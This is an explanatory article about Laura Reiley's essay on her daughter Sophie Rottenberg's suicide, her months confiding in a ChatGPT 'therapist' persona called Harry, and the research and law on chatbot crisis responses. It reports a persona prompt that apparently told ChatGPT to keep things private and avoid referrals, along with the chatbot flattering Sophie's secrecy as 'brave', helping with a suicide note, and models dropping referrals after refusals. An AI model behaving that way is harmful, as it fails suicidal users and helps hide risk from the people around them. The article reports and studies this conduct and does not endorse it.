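# Laura Reiley's essay on her daughter Sophie Rottenberg and a ChatGPT "therapist"

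## What does the essay say happened?

*What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025) is a guest essay by the American journalist Laura Reiley, which The New York Times published on 18 August 2025. Its subject is her only child, Sophie Rottenberg, a public health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025 at the age of 29. Five months later her family learned that she had confided for months in "Harry", a therapist persona that ChatGPT, the chatbot of the company OpenAI, had adopted on her instructions. Reiley asks whether such a system should alert someone who could intervene when a user describes a plan to end her life. (In the United States, anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.)

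Reiley has been a journalist for 32 years, mostly writing about food, and is an "utter amateur" on AI and mental health, she told Stephanie Hepburn in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log*, a 2026 podcast interview. She now works as a science writer at Cornell University and previously covered the business of food for The Washington Post, according to Ambrook's author biography, *Laura Reiley*. Her husband, Jonathan Rottenberg, is a psychologist at Cornell who studies depression. The New York Times disclosed at the foot of the essay that it was suing OpenAI over the use of copyrighted work.

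### From the career break to the discovery of the log

According to Rhitu Chatterjee's report for the American broadcaster NPR, *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (2026), Sophie left her job in Washington in May 2024. She spent the summer travelling and climbed Mount Kilimanjaro, then looked for work in the autumn and found little. The fullest chronology comes from an interview with Reiley in the London newspaper The Times, *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025). In it, Reiley recalls that Sophie told her in mid-October about anxiety and bad sleep, which seemed natural for someone without a job. Then Sophie began to lose hair and muscle, and blood tests showed hormonal imbalances. When she died, her family and doctors were still trying to work out whether depression was disturbing her hormones or a hormonal disorder was causing her low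 mood.

By then she was seeing a human therapist, but she hid her suicidal thoughts from the therapist while telling Harry about them. Around early November she wrote to Harry that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving but did not want to, because of what it would do to her family. She also wrote that she had told nobody about these thoughts and did not intend to.

On 14 December, Sophie resigned from a remote job she had just started and called her parents in the middle of a suicidal crisis. They drove to fetch her, and she told them the danger had passed. In January, at her parents' home in Ithaca, New York, she volunteered at a soup kitchen, took an acting class and looked after a new puppy. Her parents thought she was recovering. She died on 4 February 2025. The family searched her journals, messages and voice memos for an explanation. In July, her best friend, who was visiting,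 asked to check one more thing on Sophie's laptop and found the ChatGPT log.

### How ChatGPT came to act as Harry

A persona prompt is text that a user gives a chatbot to make it play a role. ChatGPT bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a prompt that starts by setting out a name, a profession and some rules of conduct can shape everything that follows. In about October 2024, Sophie copied a popular therapist prompt that someone had shared on Reddit and pasted it into ChatGPT. ChatGPT then introduced itself as Harry, her personal therapist, and asked for her name, as the log shows in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Reiley describes her daughter as "downloading" Harry, though using a prompt doesn't involve installing anything.

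Many other people were doing the same. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), a study of Reddit posts, describes users who wrote detailed prompts to make ChatGPT simulate a therapist, shared prompts and gave each other tips on improving them. Some turned to role-play because they found ChatGPT's ordinary answers about mental health had become general and cautious. OpenAI did not design Harry and, as far as anyone has reported, neither did Sophie, so responsibility is harder to assign than it would be for an app that a company sells as a therapist.

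Reports disagree about how far the prompt overrode ChatGPT's normal behaviour. Scripps News reported in October 2025 that the prompt told ChatGPT to keep the conversations private and not to refer Sophie to professionals or outside services, and that ChatGPT appeared to have complied. But in one published extract, ChatGPT's first item of advice is to seek professional support, and NPR found the 988 number in the same reply. ChatGPT evidently still gave its usual safety advice at least some of the time, which complicates the view that the case is about a user who switched the safeguards off.

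### What Reiley argues, and what she does not claim

Reiley acknowledges that Harry, the chatbot, "said many of the right things", and she lists several. Her complaint is that it left out what a good human listener would have added.

Reiley first criticizes the lack of challenge. A properly trained therapist would have explored or disputed Sophie's harsher or less logical thoughts, and Harry's replies did neither. Reiley blames the agreeable manner that helped make chatbots popular. This is usually called sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Reiley gave an example in a later interview, RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note* (2025). Sophie would write that she had a loving family, good friends, money and physical health, and then that she was going to take her own life. The replies never included a question about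 what seemed beyond repair in such a life. Reiley thinks her daughter believed she had ruined everything through her own greed and disappointed everyone around her. "None of that was true," Reiley told Hepburn, but the sympathetic replies did nothing to correct the belief.

ChatGPT also had no way to alert anyone. Human therapists work under codes that limit confidentiality when a life is at risk, and Reiley asks whether OpenAI should have programmed Harry to report the danger. She also raises a milder option, requiring the user to complete a safety plan (a short written list of warning signs, coping steps and people to contact) before the conversation can continue. She does not argue for either in detail. She acknowledges a tension with people's freedom to make decisions about their own lives, and leaves the problem to "smarter minds than mine".

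Reiley's central claim is that ChatGPT "catered to Sophie's impulse to hide the worst". Sophie could tell it her worst thoughts without consequences and go on appearing well to her parents, doctors and therapist. The interview in The Times gives an example that isn't in the essay. After the December crisis, her parents asked Sophie to list things she would do for herself each day. She came back with a thoughtful, well-organised list that ChatGPT had written, and her parents took it as a sign that her mind was clearing.

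Better replies would not answer this argument, because a chatbot with faultless clinical manners would be just as private a place to keep a secret, and perhaps a more attractive one. But people had reasons to hide suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, which weakens the argument, and Reiley partly concedes this. She suggests that Sophie may have held back from her therapist for fear of being sent to hospital, and she told NPR that her daughter, who had always been successful, was deeply ashamed of falling apart. Someone with those motives might have told nobody, even without a chatbot to confide in.

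Reiley has not been entirely consistent on this point. In October 2025 she told Scripps News that nobody can know whether Sophie would have been more inclined to confide in a person without ChatGPT. In the summer of 2026 she told NPR that without it there would "likely" have been more spillover into her daughter's real relationships, "and she might be alive today". The log cannot show what Sophie would have told a friend if ChatGPT had not been there, because it holds only what she told ChatGPT.

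Reiley does not accuse Harry, the ChatGPT "therapist", of causing her daughter's death. "Harry didn't kill Sophie," she writes. She notes that a human therapist might have encouraged inpatient treatment or had Sophie committed against her will, but says, "We can't know if that would have saved her." She says only that an alert "might have helped".

### What kind of evidence this is

The essay is a bereaved parent's account, written within weeks of a terrible discovery. It quotes a handful of extracts from a private log of nearly 1,800 pages. Reiley chose the extracts, so a reader of the essay alone cannot tell how typical they are. NPR, to which she later gave the log, found that Sophie had mostly used ChatGPT as a personal assistant, for recipes, cover letters and even puppy names. That does not make the exchanges about suicide any less serious.

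The messages are also undated, according to The Times, so Reiley presumably worked out "sometime around early November" from what they mention. The broad order of events is probably right, but the log doesn't contain enough to establish finer details, such as which reply came just before a turn for the worse. It also gives little sign of what Sophie did after the chats, and NPR could not establish whether she ever contacted 988.

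NPR's reporting supports the essay's account. Its reporter worked from the log and showed it to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity, and the extracts NPR published match those in the essay. In a statement to NPR, OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and did not dispute the account. The case also appears as Incident 1190 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, under the title *Family Reportedly Discovers ChatGPT Logs Detailing Suicidal Ideation Prior to Daughter's Death*. The entry makes the case easy to find and cite, but it adds no independent confirmation because it rests only on the essay itself and the interview in The Times. It uses the essay's publication date as the date of the incident, and an automatic classifier filed the case under "overreliance and unsafe use".

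The published accounts disagree most about what the family knew. In the essay, Reiley writes that Sophie told her parents in December that she was suicidal, and the two longest interviews describe the telephone call of 14 December. But Speaking of Suicide (2025), a suicide-prevention site the essay refers readers to for help, wrote that no human knew Sophie intended to kill herself. Scripps News reported that nobody knew she was even considering it, and quoted Reiley as saying that no one "at any point" thought she was at risk of self-harm.

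These statements are consistent only if the parents knew about the crisis but not the history behind it. They knew from mid-December that their daughter had come close to suicide, but Sophie then persuaded them that it had been a passing thought. They did not know, as Reiley told The Times, that she had been struggling with such thoughts "in an ongoing way", or that she had described a plan weeks earlier. An alert in November would therefore have told them something entirely new. By January, they already knew about one crisis and believed it was over, so an alert would have been valuable for showing them that they were mistaken.

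The accounts also differ on a smaller point, which is where Sophie was living. NPR reports that she moved in with her parents in the autumn, while The Times reports that she lived alone until the December crisis and describes the isolation as part of her decline. If The Times is right, her parents had far less chance to notice anything during the weeks when she first wrote to Harry about suicide.

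### What Reiley did next

Reiley began giving interviews within days. On 22 August 2025 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ published *The real-life dangers of AI therapy*, in which she said that a statement of intent with a date attached should trigger "a mechanism by which it alerts authorities". Other broadcasters followed, including PBS in the United States. She and her husband decided not to sue OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died after long exchanges with ChatGPT, sued the company, and his father testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Reiley told The Times, "I am not blaming AI for her death," and added that if millions of vulnerable people use something that may harm them, it is a faulty consumer product.

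She developed this product-safety argument with Hepburn. People have often been harmed by using products for something other than their stated purpose, and courts and legislators did not treat that purpose as decisive. She therefore gives little weight to disclaimers that a chatbot is only for entertainment. She also expects little from voluntary measures, because companies don't want to add anything that would slow their audience growth.

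Reiley told The Times that the technology will probably do "more good than harm", provided that people bring the harm under control quickly. She told RNZ that it could become a powerful therapeutic tool if mental health professionals helped to set the standards. Some of her requests are narrow. She wants a chatbot to refuse outright to help with a suicide note and to remind users often that it is not a person.

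She has become less definite about alerts. In the 2026 podcast she hoped for "some secondary mode" that a clear, explicit plan would set off, perhaps with outside help, but admitted that she did not know what form it should take. She was concerned about privacy, because she said many people confide in chatbots knowing that a chatbot cannot inform their families or have them committed. If a system could do so, the people it was meant to protect might stop using it. She still wants legislation and has spent much of the past year asking for it, but she doubts that banning chatbots for everyone under 18 would work. Such a ban would not have covered her daughter.

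## What did the chatbot do well, and where did it fail?

The published parts of Sophie's log support Reiley's remark that Harry said many of the right things, but they also show what it tended to leave out. Only a few of the exchanges about suicide have become public, so nobody outside the family and NPR can tell how many of the replies were good and how many were bad.

### What Harry told Sophie

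In early autumn 2024, Sophie asked ChatGPT for a morning routine that would leave her "feeling emotionally regulated". It replied with a three-point plan, with a few options under each point. NPR found in the log that she also asked about psychiatric drugs, sleep medication and supplements, including doses and possible interactions. Reiley first reacted to these exchanges with "blind rage", because ChatGPT answered as though it were a qualified clinician. She conceded that her daughter had asked for the advice.

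On Sophie's bad days, ChatGPT's replies as Harry were sympathetic and sometimes included open questions, at least about her low mood. When she wrote that she felt terrible, Harry asked what was weighing on her and how her body and mind were feeling, according to the extracts in The New York Times.

When Sophie wrote that intermittent suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her recovery, Harry praised her for being brave enough to share them and gave her a six-step list. The list advised her to see a therapist, ask a doctor about medication, and make a safety plan with 988 among the contacts. At another point, Harry advised her to limit her access to anything she might use to harm herself. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who later read the log for NPR, tells the psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025) that limiting access is among the most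 effective strategies in suicide prevention.

Harry's reply to Sophie's stated plan was less thorough. The chatbot urged her to reach out to someone immediately, told her that her life had worth, and asked how it could keep supporting her. The published reply includes no question about whether she was safe that night or whom she could call. Reiley told The Times that meditation and breathing exercises, which Harry recommended at various points, were inadequate for someone so ill. She told NPR that her daughter "clearly found the chatbot's advice ignorable", probably because so much of it came in bullet points.

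These replies show that ChatGPT did not reliably follow the persona prompt's instruction against referrals, although Scripps News reported that it appeared to have done so. The word "refer" may have caused part of the confusion. Reiley told The Times that Harry was unable to refer her daughter to a mental health professional, which is true in the clinical sense of handing a patient over to a colleague. ChatGPT could only advise Sophie to contact a professional herself. It may also have followed the instruction in unpublished exchanges.

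ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note but later helped with one. NPR reports that it wrote the note, while the essay and The Times describe it as revising what Sophie had already written.

### What a clinician would have done differently

Whiteside's main criticism is that ChatGPT "was responding to Sophie's request" and not necessarily to her state of mind. If Sophie asked for a routine, it gave her one. Whiteside told NPR that if she knew a patient was suicidal, she would talk about the suicidal thoughts first. She would ask what they had been like that day, when the first one came and what had happened just before it. The answers help identify what triggers the thoughts, which a general list of coping strategies can't do.

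Whiteside also saw shame in the log, and ChatGPT neither recognised it nor asked about it. When Sophie wrote that she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, Whiteside thought this "really warranted an exploration of why". ChatGPT could have told Sophie that many people who once thought they could never confide in anyone later found someone they trusted. It could then have helped her work out what to say to her therapist or her parents.

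Reiley also complains that Harry never carried out a risk assessment. Clinicians often structure one with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, whose levels run from a wish to be dead to a specific plan with intent to act. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes a simpler method called Question, Persuade, Refer, which people without clinical training can learn. The helper asks directly whether the person is thinking of suicide and has a plan, tries to persuade them to accept help, and directs them to it. In the published replies, Harry refers Sophie to help but makes little effort to persuade her to accept it, and he never asks the direct question.

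A risk score from Harry would have predicted little, however. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an estimate by Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Assessments also often miss people who do die. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites figures on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at the last contact. The better reason to ask is that Sophie's answers would have shown what kind of help she needed, and she might well have answered honestly. The same paper describes a study in which people who believed a virtual interviewer was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things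 about themselves than people who thought a human was behind it.

### Sycophancy and "beneficial friction"

In her interview with Scripps News, Reiley called the missing challenge "beneficial friction". She said people usually work through a problem by trying out their thoughts on someone else and watching the reaction. The chatbot praised Sophie for a disclosure that kept her secret from other people, and Reiley particularly objects to the word "brave". She told Hepburn that Sophie was not being brave, because she was telling a machine what she could not tell her parents, her therapist or her best friend.

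The usual explanation for such replies is how companies train chatbots. After a language model learns to predict text, the developer trains it further on people's judgments of its replies, so that it produces more of what they prefer. People tend to like warmth and agreement, and they mostly judge a reply on its own, soon after reading it. A message that thanks someone for opening up may therefore be rated higher than an awkward question about why she has not told her therapist, even if the question would help her more over the following month.

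OpenAI has described this problem in its own product. In April 2025 it withdrew a ChatGPT update that users had found too flattering. Its statement, reproduced in Belshaw's *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"*, said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Sophie had died two months earlier, so that update cannot explain her conversations, but the tendency is older and more widespread. Cheng and colleagues, whose work Peart and colleagues summarise, found that 11 widely used models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating others. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025) cites Oxford research in which training models to be warmer made them less reliable.

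Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association gave NPR a harsher explanation, that companies build chatbots to flatter users because their business depends on keeping people engaged. That may be true, but training chatbots on short-term approval would produce much the same replies even if no one intended it.

Sycophancy doesn't explain everything in the log. Harry never agreed that Sophie should die, and its lists of professional resources didn't flatter her. The missing questions look more like a limit of safety training that taught the model to recognise a suicidal message and answer with sympathy and a referral. Harry did that, but had little else to offer when Sophie said she would not act on the advice.

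### What happens now when a user refuses help

Mental health experts who spoke to Chatterjee in 2026 thought general chatbots had become much safer since Sophie's death. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test of that opinion. Their term "therapeutic redirection" means urging a suicidal user to seek help from people, which amounts to a referral.

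In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation opened with one of 15 statements adapted from the Columbia scale. Five expressed a wish to be dead, five expressed thoughts of suicide and five expressed an intention to act on them. Whenever the chatbot recommended a person or service outside the conversation, the simulated user declined with a set line, such as "I'd rather just keep talking to you." This went on until a reply contained no referral or the user had refused ten times. The user then changed the subject and sent ten messages about medieval history, which tested whether the chatbot would bring up the disclosure again unprompted.

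The chatbot's first replies were almost all sound. Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. Nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource. In addition, 72.6% of first replies asked about the user's safety, which Harry's published reply to Sophie's plan did not do.

Nepal and colleagues counted how many refusals each chatbot withstood before it stopped recommending outside help. The average ranged from 0.01 out of 10 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations.

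Sophie told Harry that she hadn't opened up to anyone about her suicidal ideation and didn't plan to. If a user wrote that today, just after a chatbot had recommended a therapist, the averages suggest that Claude Opus 5.5 would stop recommending outside help, ask whether she was safe and offer to keep talking. Gemini 3.7 Flash would repeat its recommendation and remind her of its own limitations, but would probably not ask about her safety. Hardly any chatbot would ask Whiteside's question about why she could not tell her therapist. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping the user.

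The table shows results for six of the chatbots. The first column gives percentages of conversations, and the others give percentages of replies during the refusals.

| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Asked about safety | Asked about barriers to seeking help | Acknowledged its limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7 | 97.4 | 2.4 | 26.4 |
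| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0 | 97.0 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0 | 98.4 | 0.8 | 19.8 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0 | 79.9 | 12.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

Chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of -0.80 across the 17 chatbots). In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave the user crisis numbers. When the user preferred to keep talking to it, it answered, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The reply was kind and also asked about safety, but it accepted the role Harry had in Sophie's life.

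The severity of the disclosure made less difference than the choice of chatbot. On average, the chatbots persisted through 3.01 refusals after a wish to be dead and 4.27 after a statement of intent. The gap was wider once the subject had changed, when they returned to the referral in 40.0% of conversations that began with a wish to be dead and 68.4% of those that began with intent.

Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions in five product lines, and the newer version persisted less in all five. The average fell by about half in OpenAI's two lines, while the Claude lines started near zero and had little room to fall. The study's results can't explain the decline, and they don't show that newer versions are more dangerous. Nobody has established how often a chatbot should repeat a referral, and someone who has read the same crisis number nine times may close the window. The lack of questions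 about barriers to getting help is harder to defend, because working through them is central to Question, Persuade, Refer training. However, no one has yet tested whether this works when a chatbot does it.

The user in these conversations was a script with no age, history or circumstances. Its refusals always used the same words, whereas a real person might explain a refusal or take it back. Nepal and colleagues also accessed the models directly, without the extra instructions and safety layers that a consumer app may add. They did not ask any chatbot to play a therapist, so the results may not hold for a persona like Harry. A language model classified the content of the replies, and the researchers checked its classifications against one person's coding of 100 replies.

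### Distress scattered through ordinary requests

Unlike Sophie's log, each of those conversations also opened with suicide. Peart and colleagues studied what happens when the warning signs are fainter and mixed in with requests for help with dinner or a message to a friend. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each with five cues. In a depression scenario, the user might apologise for a slow reply and mention sleeping badly. The simulated user gave all five cues in one message or spread them over 21, and two of the support workers decided how strong a response each case needed.

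GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 59% of conversations when the cues appeared together and in 3% when they were scattered, compared with 97% and 87% for Claude Opus 5. The support workers' expectations hardly changed between the two conditions. None of the cues amounted to a plan to die, so the experiment is more relevant to the weeks when Sophie was asking about sleep and supplements than to her message in November. Claude Opus 5 did best of the six models here, but it was among the quickest to drop a referral in the study by Nepal and colleagues, so a chatbot that is good at noticing distress can still stop suggesting outside help at the first refusal.

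### What the validated safety tests measure

Belli, Bentley and colleagues built the most developed public test in this area, VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), at the mental health company Spring Health (*VERA-MH*, 2026). One language model simulates 100 users, with varying levels of suicide risk and willingness to disclose it, in conversations of up to 30 turns. A second model then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation to rate how well the chatbot detected possible risk, confirmed it with clarifying questions, guided the user to human care, kept the conversation supportive and respected the limits of an AI. If risk arose, each rating is "best practice", "suboptimal" or "high potential for harm".

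Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared an earlier version of the automated judge with six clinicians, all Spring Health employees, on 90 simulated conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another and the judge scored 0.81 with their consensus. The judge's ratings are about as consistent as the clinicians' own. But when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

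In half of those conversations, the judge found a high potential for harm because the chatbot had not confirmed whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. The chatbots included GPT-4o, one of the models ChatGPT ran on when Sophie used it. Harry's published reply to her plan has the same fault. Her log would probably have scored better on guiding her to human care, but to get full marks for that, a chatbot must also address whatever keeps the user from seeking help.

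VERA-MH would still miss much of what made Sophie's case difficult. Its simulated users were often not as guarded or as open as instructed, and clinicians' ratings matched the intended level of disclosure only 36.5% of the time. The test treats every conversation as new, so it cannot measure trust that builds over months. It also scores only the text of the replies, so a chatbot would get no credit for bringing another person into the conversation.

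## Should a chatbot have to report a suicidal user?

Reiley bases her argument for an alert on the duty of human therapists, who have to act when a patient describes a plan to end her life. Sophie was using Harry as her therapist and described such a plan to it. By this reasoning, OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to act as well.

In the essay, Reiley raises this only as a question, but she was more definite with Hepburn. Many depressed people say they wish they were dead, she said, but once a patient names a day and a method, therapists are "obliged to alert civil authorities" and to talk about inpatient treatment.

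### What US law requires of therapists

"Mandatory reporting" usually refers to abuse. Every US state requires therapists to report suspected child abuse, whether or not the patient agrees. Those laws do not cover an adult's plan to end her own life.

Therapists also have duties when a patient threatens someone else. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, killed a young woman named Tatiana Tarasoff after telling his therapist that he meant to. Campus police had detained him but let him go when he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned her or her parents. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows a patient is likely to injure an identifiable person must use reasonable care to prevent it, which can mean warning the victim and telling the police.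 Many states then passed laws on the subject. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* counted 37, some of which required clinicians to warn while others only permitted it.

Reiley's position is closer to that of Melanie and Robert Bellah, whose daughter Tammy died by suicide in 1973 while they were living temporarily in another state. Tammy's psychiatrist had written in his notes that she was disposed to suicide, but her parents said he never told them how serious her condition was. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the California Court of Appeal agreed that a psychiatrist has a duty of care towards a suicidal patient and must take suitable preventive steps, but it rejected the parents' claim that he'd had a duty to tell them. The court said that *Tarasoff* allows a therapist to break a confidence to avert danger to others, and that a duty to disclose an outpatient's suicidal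 tendencies "could well inhibit psychiatric treatment".

California therapists still work under this rule, as Griffin (2011), a lawyer for a therapists' association, explains in an article he revised in 2022. They must take reasonable steps, but there is no fixed list of them. A therapist might see the client more often, consult a psychiatrist, arrange a hospital stay or involve a relative. State law permits but doesn't require a therapist to tell a relative or the police when that is necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified* that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, similarly lets clinicians disclose a risk of self-harm, even to the police.

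Some states do require a report. Sophie's therapist was in Ithaca, according to NPR, so New York's law is the most relevant. *Reports of substantial risk or threat of harm by mental health professionals*, a section of law published by the New York State Senate, requires clinicians to report any patient who is likely to do serious harm "to self or others". The report goes to a county official. If the official agrees with it, he or she passes the patient's name to the state's criminal justice division, which may use it only to decide whether the patient can hold a gun licence or own a firearm. According to Nassau County's *Article 9.46*, a guide for clinicians, suicide threats count, but a report "will not help a mentally ill person receive emergency services".

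If Sophie had told her therapist in November what she told Harry, the therapist might well have had to report her. The report would not have gone to her parents or led anyone to visit her. Any real help would have depended on what else the therapist decided to do.

New Jersey goes further with its 2018 law, *An Act concerning health care professionals' duty to warn and protect*, which covers patients who threaten imminent, serious violence against themselves. The clinician can meet the duty by arranging voluntary admission, starting commitment proceedings or telling the police. In every case, the clinician must also give the patient's name to the local police, who check for gun permits. The law mentions warning a suicidal patient's parents only if the patient is under 18. It might not have applied to Sophie's message, because the threat has to be imminent and she wrote the message weeks before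 the date she gave.

None of these three states requires a therapist to tell an adult patient's family, so requiring a chatbot to alert Sophie's parents would have held it to a stricter rule than her own therapist.

Reiley is more accurate about professional practice. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in an American journal of psychiatry and law, describes how therapists explain at the outset when they must break confidentiality, including in cases of suicidal intent. Her first premise is right if "act" means taking the danger seriously and responding suitably, but wrong in most cases like her daughter's if it means telling someone.

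### Was Harry a therapist in the relevant sense?

A clinician's legal duties come from a professional relationship, and Harry's introducing itself as Sophie's personal therapist doesn't by itself create one. Griffin cites a 1988 case, *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, in which the court found that pastoral counsellors had no such duty, even though they were humans who knew the person they were counselling.

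The law could treat chatbots differently. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in the Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations* (2026), wonders whether a therapist's obligation to warn might be appropriate "to the extent that someone is substituting chat for a therapist". He was discussing users who plan violence, but his test would fit Sophie's case. The test would be hard to apply because people can ask ChatGPT for the same kind of support without a persona prompt like the one Sophie used to make it a therapist. If the duty depended on the prompt, users could avoid it by leaving the prompt out. But the comparison with therapists would no longer explain why OpenAI has the duty if it covered every conversation in which someone mentions a plan.

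Reiley could instead base her argument on who knew Sophie was suicidal. In November, Sophie had told only ChatGPT, so only OpenAI could have raised an alarm. This seems to me the better argument, although no one at OpenAI is known to have read the message. A therapist also usually has a patient's address and an emergency contact, while OpenAI may have had little more than an email address.

Canadian law professor Sophie Nunnelley raises a different concern in *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* (2026), where she calls a duty to report "only the tip of the regulatory iceberg". Therapists must also protect privacy, act in the patient's best interest, meet a standard of care and obtain informed consent, and these obligations help make it safe to confide in them. A chatbot with only the duty to report would take on the part of a therapist's role that suicidal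 people most fear, without the obligations that protect them.

### A compulsory safety plan

Reiley's milder proposal is to make the user complete a safety plan before the chat continues. It avoids most of these difficulties because the chatbot doesn't report the user to anyone. Harry only suggested a plan, which Sophie was free to ignore.

The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention advises people to plan before an acute crisis, because during one they think less flexibly and lose access to their usual ways of coping. *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, a 2026 article on the technology-policy blog Techdirt, cites this advice. Sophie wrote to Harry weeks before the date she had in mind, which left time to make such a plan.

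However, a completed form can reassure people without protecting anyone. Griffin describes a related and common practice in which therapists ask clients to sign an agreement not to harm themselves. There is little evidence that it prevents suicide without other treatment. A safety plan is more practical, but ChatGPT could easily write all of it for the user. A list that ChatGPT wrote for Sophie had already led her parents to think she was recovering.

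A user who did not want to fill in the plan could also open a new conversation or try another chatbot. Techdirt warns that chatbots that stop engaging may make people feel they are beyond help. It would be safer for the chatbot to keep talking while working through the plan with the user, and to ask who could go on the contact list and what made it hard to call them.

### Would people still confide in a chatbot that reports?

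Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker at the University of Denver who once hid her own suicidal thoughts, replied to the essay eight days after it appeared. In *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025), she calls it "unfair to blame ChatGPT for Sophie's secrecy". People concealed such thoughts long before AI, and she quotes an 1865 study about a patient who stopped expressing them because she noticed that people watched her carefully whenever she did.

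Freedenthal also cites two modern studies. In an Australian study of adolescents and young adults who had experienced suicidal thoughts, 39% said they had not told their therapist. In the other, 48% of American adults who had considered suicide said they had hidden it from a therapist or physician. Some people hide suicidal thoughts to protect their families, some out of shame, and many because they fear that the police will take them to a psychiatric hospital. She predicts that if ChatGPT started notifying the police, hotline staff or anyone else, "far fewer suicidal people will confide in it".

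The figures show that secrecy is common even in treatment, but not how much of it comes from fear of being reported. Nobody has tested the prediction on a chatbot that reports. Cheon and colleagues cite research in which fear of coercive intervention led people to conceal suicidal thoughts from clinicians. They also cite a fall in views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance, though they acknowledge that this is only an analogy. I think the prediction is probably right, but the size of the effect is unknown.

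How much the effect would matter depends on what people gain from confiding in a chatbot. Freedenthal thinks it is better than being entirely alone with suicidal thoughts, provided that the chatbot replies soundly and does not encourage or advise the person to die. The 2026 Techdirt article quotes an anonymous user who said that ChatGPT "saved my life" and who valued being able to talk about suicide without anyone calling the police. It also mentions a survey in which over 90% of young people who had used chatbots for mental health support found the conversations helpful. These accounts should be taken seriously, but they come only from people who survived, and a helpful conversation has not necessarily prevented a death.

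Reiley told Hepburn that Sophie used ChatGPT as "a release valve" so she could keep her secret. If that is typical, discouraging people from confiding in chatbots could push some of them towards a friend or a therapist, but others would tell nobody. Sophie's own choice fits either view, because she confided in ChatGPT, which could not report her, rather than in her therapist.

Privacy is a separate objection, because it would apply even if people kept confiding in chatbots. In September 2025, Techdirt argued that demands to hold AI companies liable for suicides lead to surveillance. After the Raine family sued, OpenAI said its staff review the conversations of users who are planning to harm others and may contact the police. The article questions whether employees can judge when police contact would help someone and when it could end in a fatal confrontation. The example is weakened by OpenAI's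 statement, in the same announcement, that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. But the privacy objection still holds, because a company has to scan the conversations of everyone who might need help, even if it alerts only a sympathetic relative.

Reiley accepts much of this. She wrote in the essay that talking to a robot "had fewer consequences" for Sophie than talking to a therapist. She replies that companies will not act without legislation. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Freedenthal's objection, because a chatbot legally required to report would discourage people just as much as one that did so voluntarily.

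### How many alerts would there be?

OpenAI reported in autumn 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations that include "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". NPR applied that percentage to OpenAI's figure of 900 million weekly users and got 1.35 million people a week. The estimate is rough because the percentage may have changed and depends on how OpenAI classifies conversations.

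Suppose a detector catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. I invented both rates for illustration. Each week, the detector would produce about 1.2 million correct alerts, miss 135,000 people, and wrongly flag about 0.9 million of the remaining 898.65 million users. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the rate of false flags.

| Invented rate of false flags | Correct alerts a week | False alerts a week | Share of alerts that are correct |
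|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.2 million | 0.09 million | 93% |
| 0.1% | 1.2 million | 0.9 million | 57% |
| 1% | 1.2 million | 9.0 million | 12% |

An alert is correct if the user expressed a suicidal plan or intent. If Litman's estimate is right, a correct alert would still usually concern someone who was going to survive.

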